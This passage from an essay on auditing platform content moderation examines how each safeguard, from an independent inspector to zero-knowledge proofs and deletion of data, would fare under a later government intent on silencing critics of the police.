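Suppose that a year after the audit, voters elect a government that wants to silence critics of the police. It replaces the inspector in its first month and later changes the law.

| Safeguard | How the government gets round it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspector | Appoints a loyalist | Reports she has already published |
| Stated purpose | Adds "public order" to the permitted purposes | Nothing |
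| Court approval and the right to contest | Changes the law or the judges | Nothing |
| Public logs of queries and removal requests | Stops publishing them | Copies that other people have saved |
| Equal reporting of errors | Audits only posts left up | Earlier figures for comparison |
| Statistics only | Orders the platform to hand over the records | Regulator's files with no names in them |
| Data that the platform deleted or never collected | Orders it to collect the data from now on | No record of the past |

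The legal safeguards depend on courts and legislatures, and they fail once a government controls both. They can still slow that government down, which matters if the courts remain independent until the next election. People also have a warning if a public log suddenly stops.

Not collecting data protects people even without a court's help. The new inspector can search her predecessor's files for critics of the police, but she will find only the number 80. By contrast, Amsterdam's population registry already held the addresses of the city's Jewish residents when the German occupation began.

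However, the platform still has the posts, and the secure environment might make them easier to obtain because the server already exists, its staff already know how to answer official questions, and a decree could raise the privacy budget. Keeping the records away from the regulator prevents misuse of her files, but the state could still order the platform to hand over the posts.

This government can use zero-knowledge proofs too. It could make the platform commit to a model that removes criticism of the police, then demand proofs that the platform used that model on a random sample of posts. The government would be more likely to catch the platform if it disobeyed, without needing to see the weights.

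Only deletion protects users from an order to hand over old records, but deleting too much would make honest audits impossible. EU users have six months to complain about a removal, so the platform has to keep the post and the reason for removing it for at least that long. Auditors also need the score and the threshold. But neither complaints nor audits require a list of everyone who viewed or shared the protest post. If the platform deleted that list within days, the new government could order the platform to keep such lists in future but couldn't use last year's to find the people who had planned to come.
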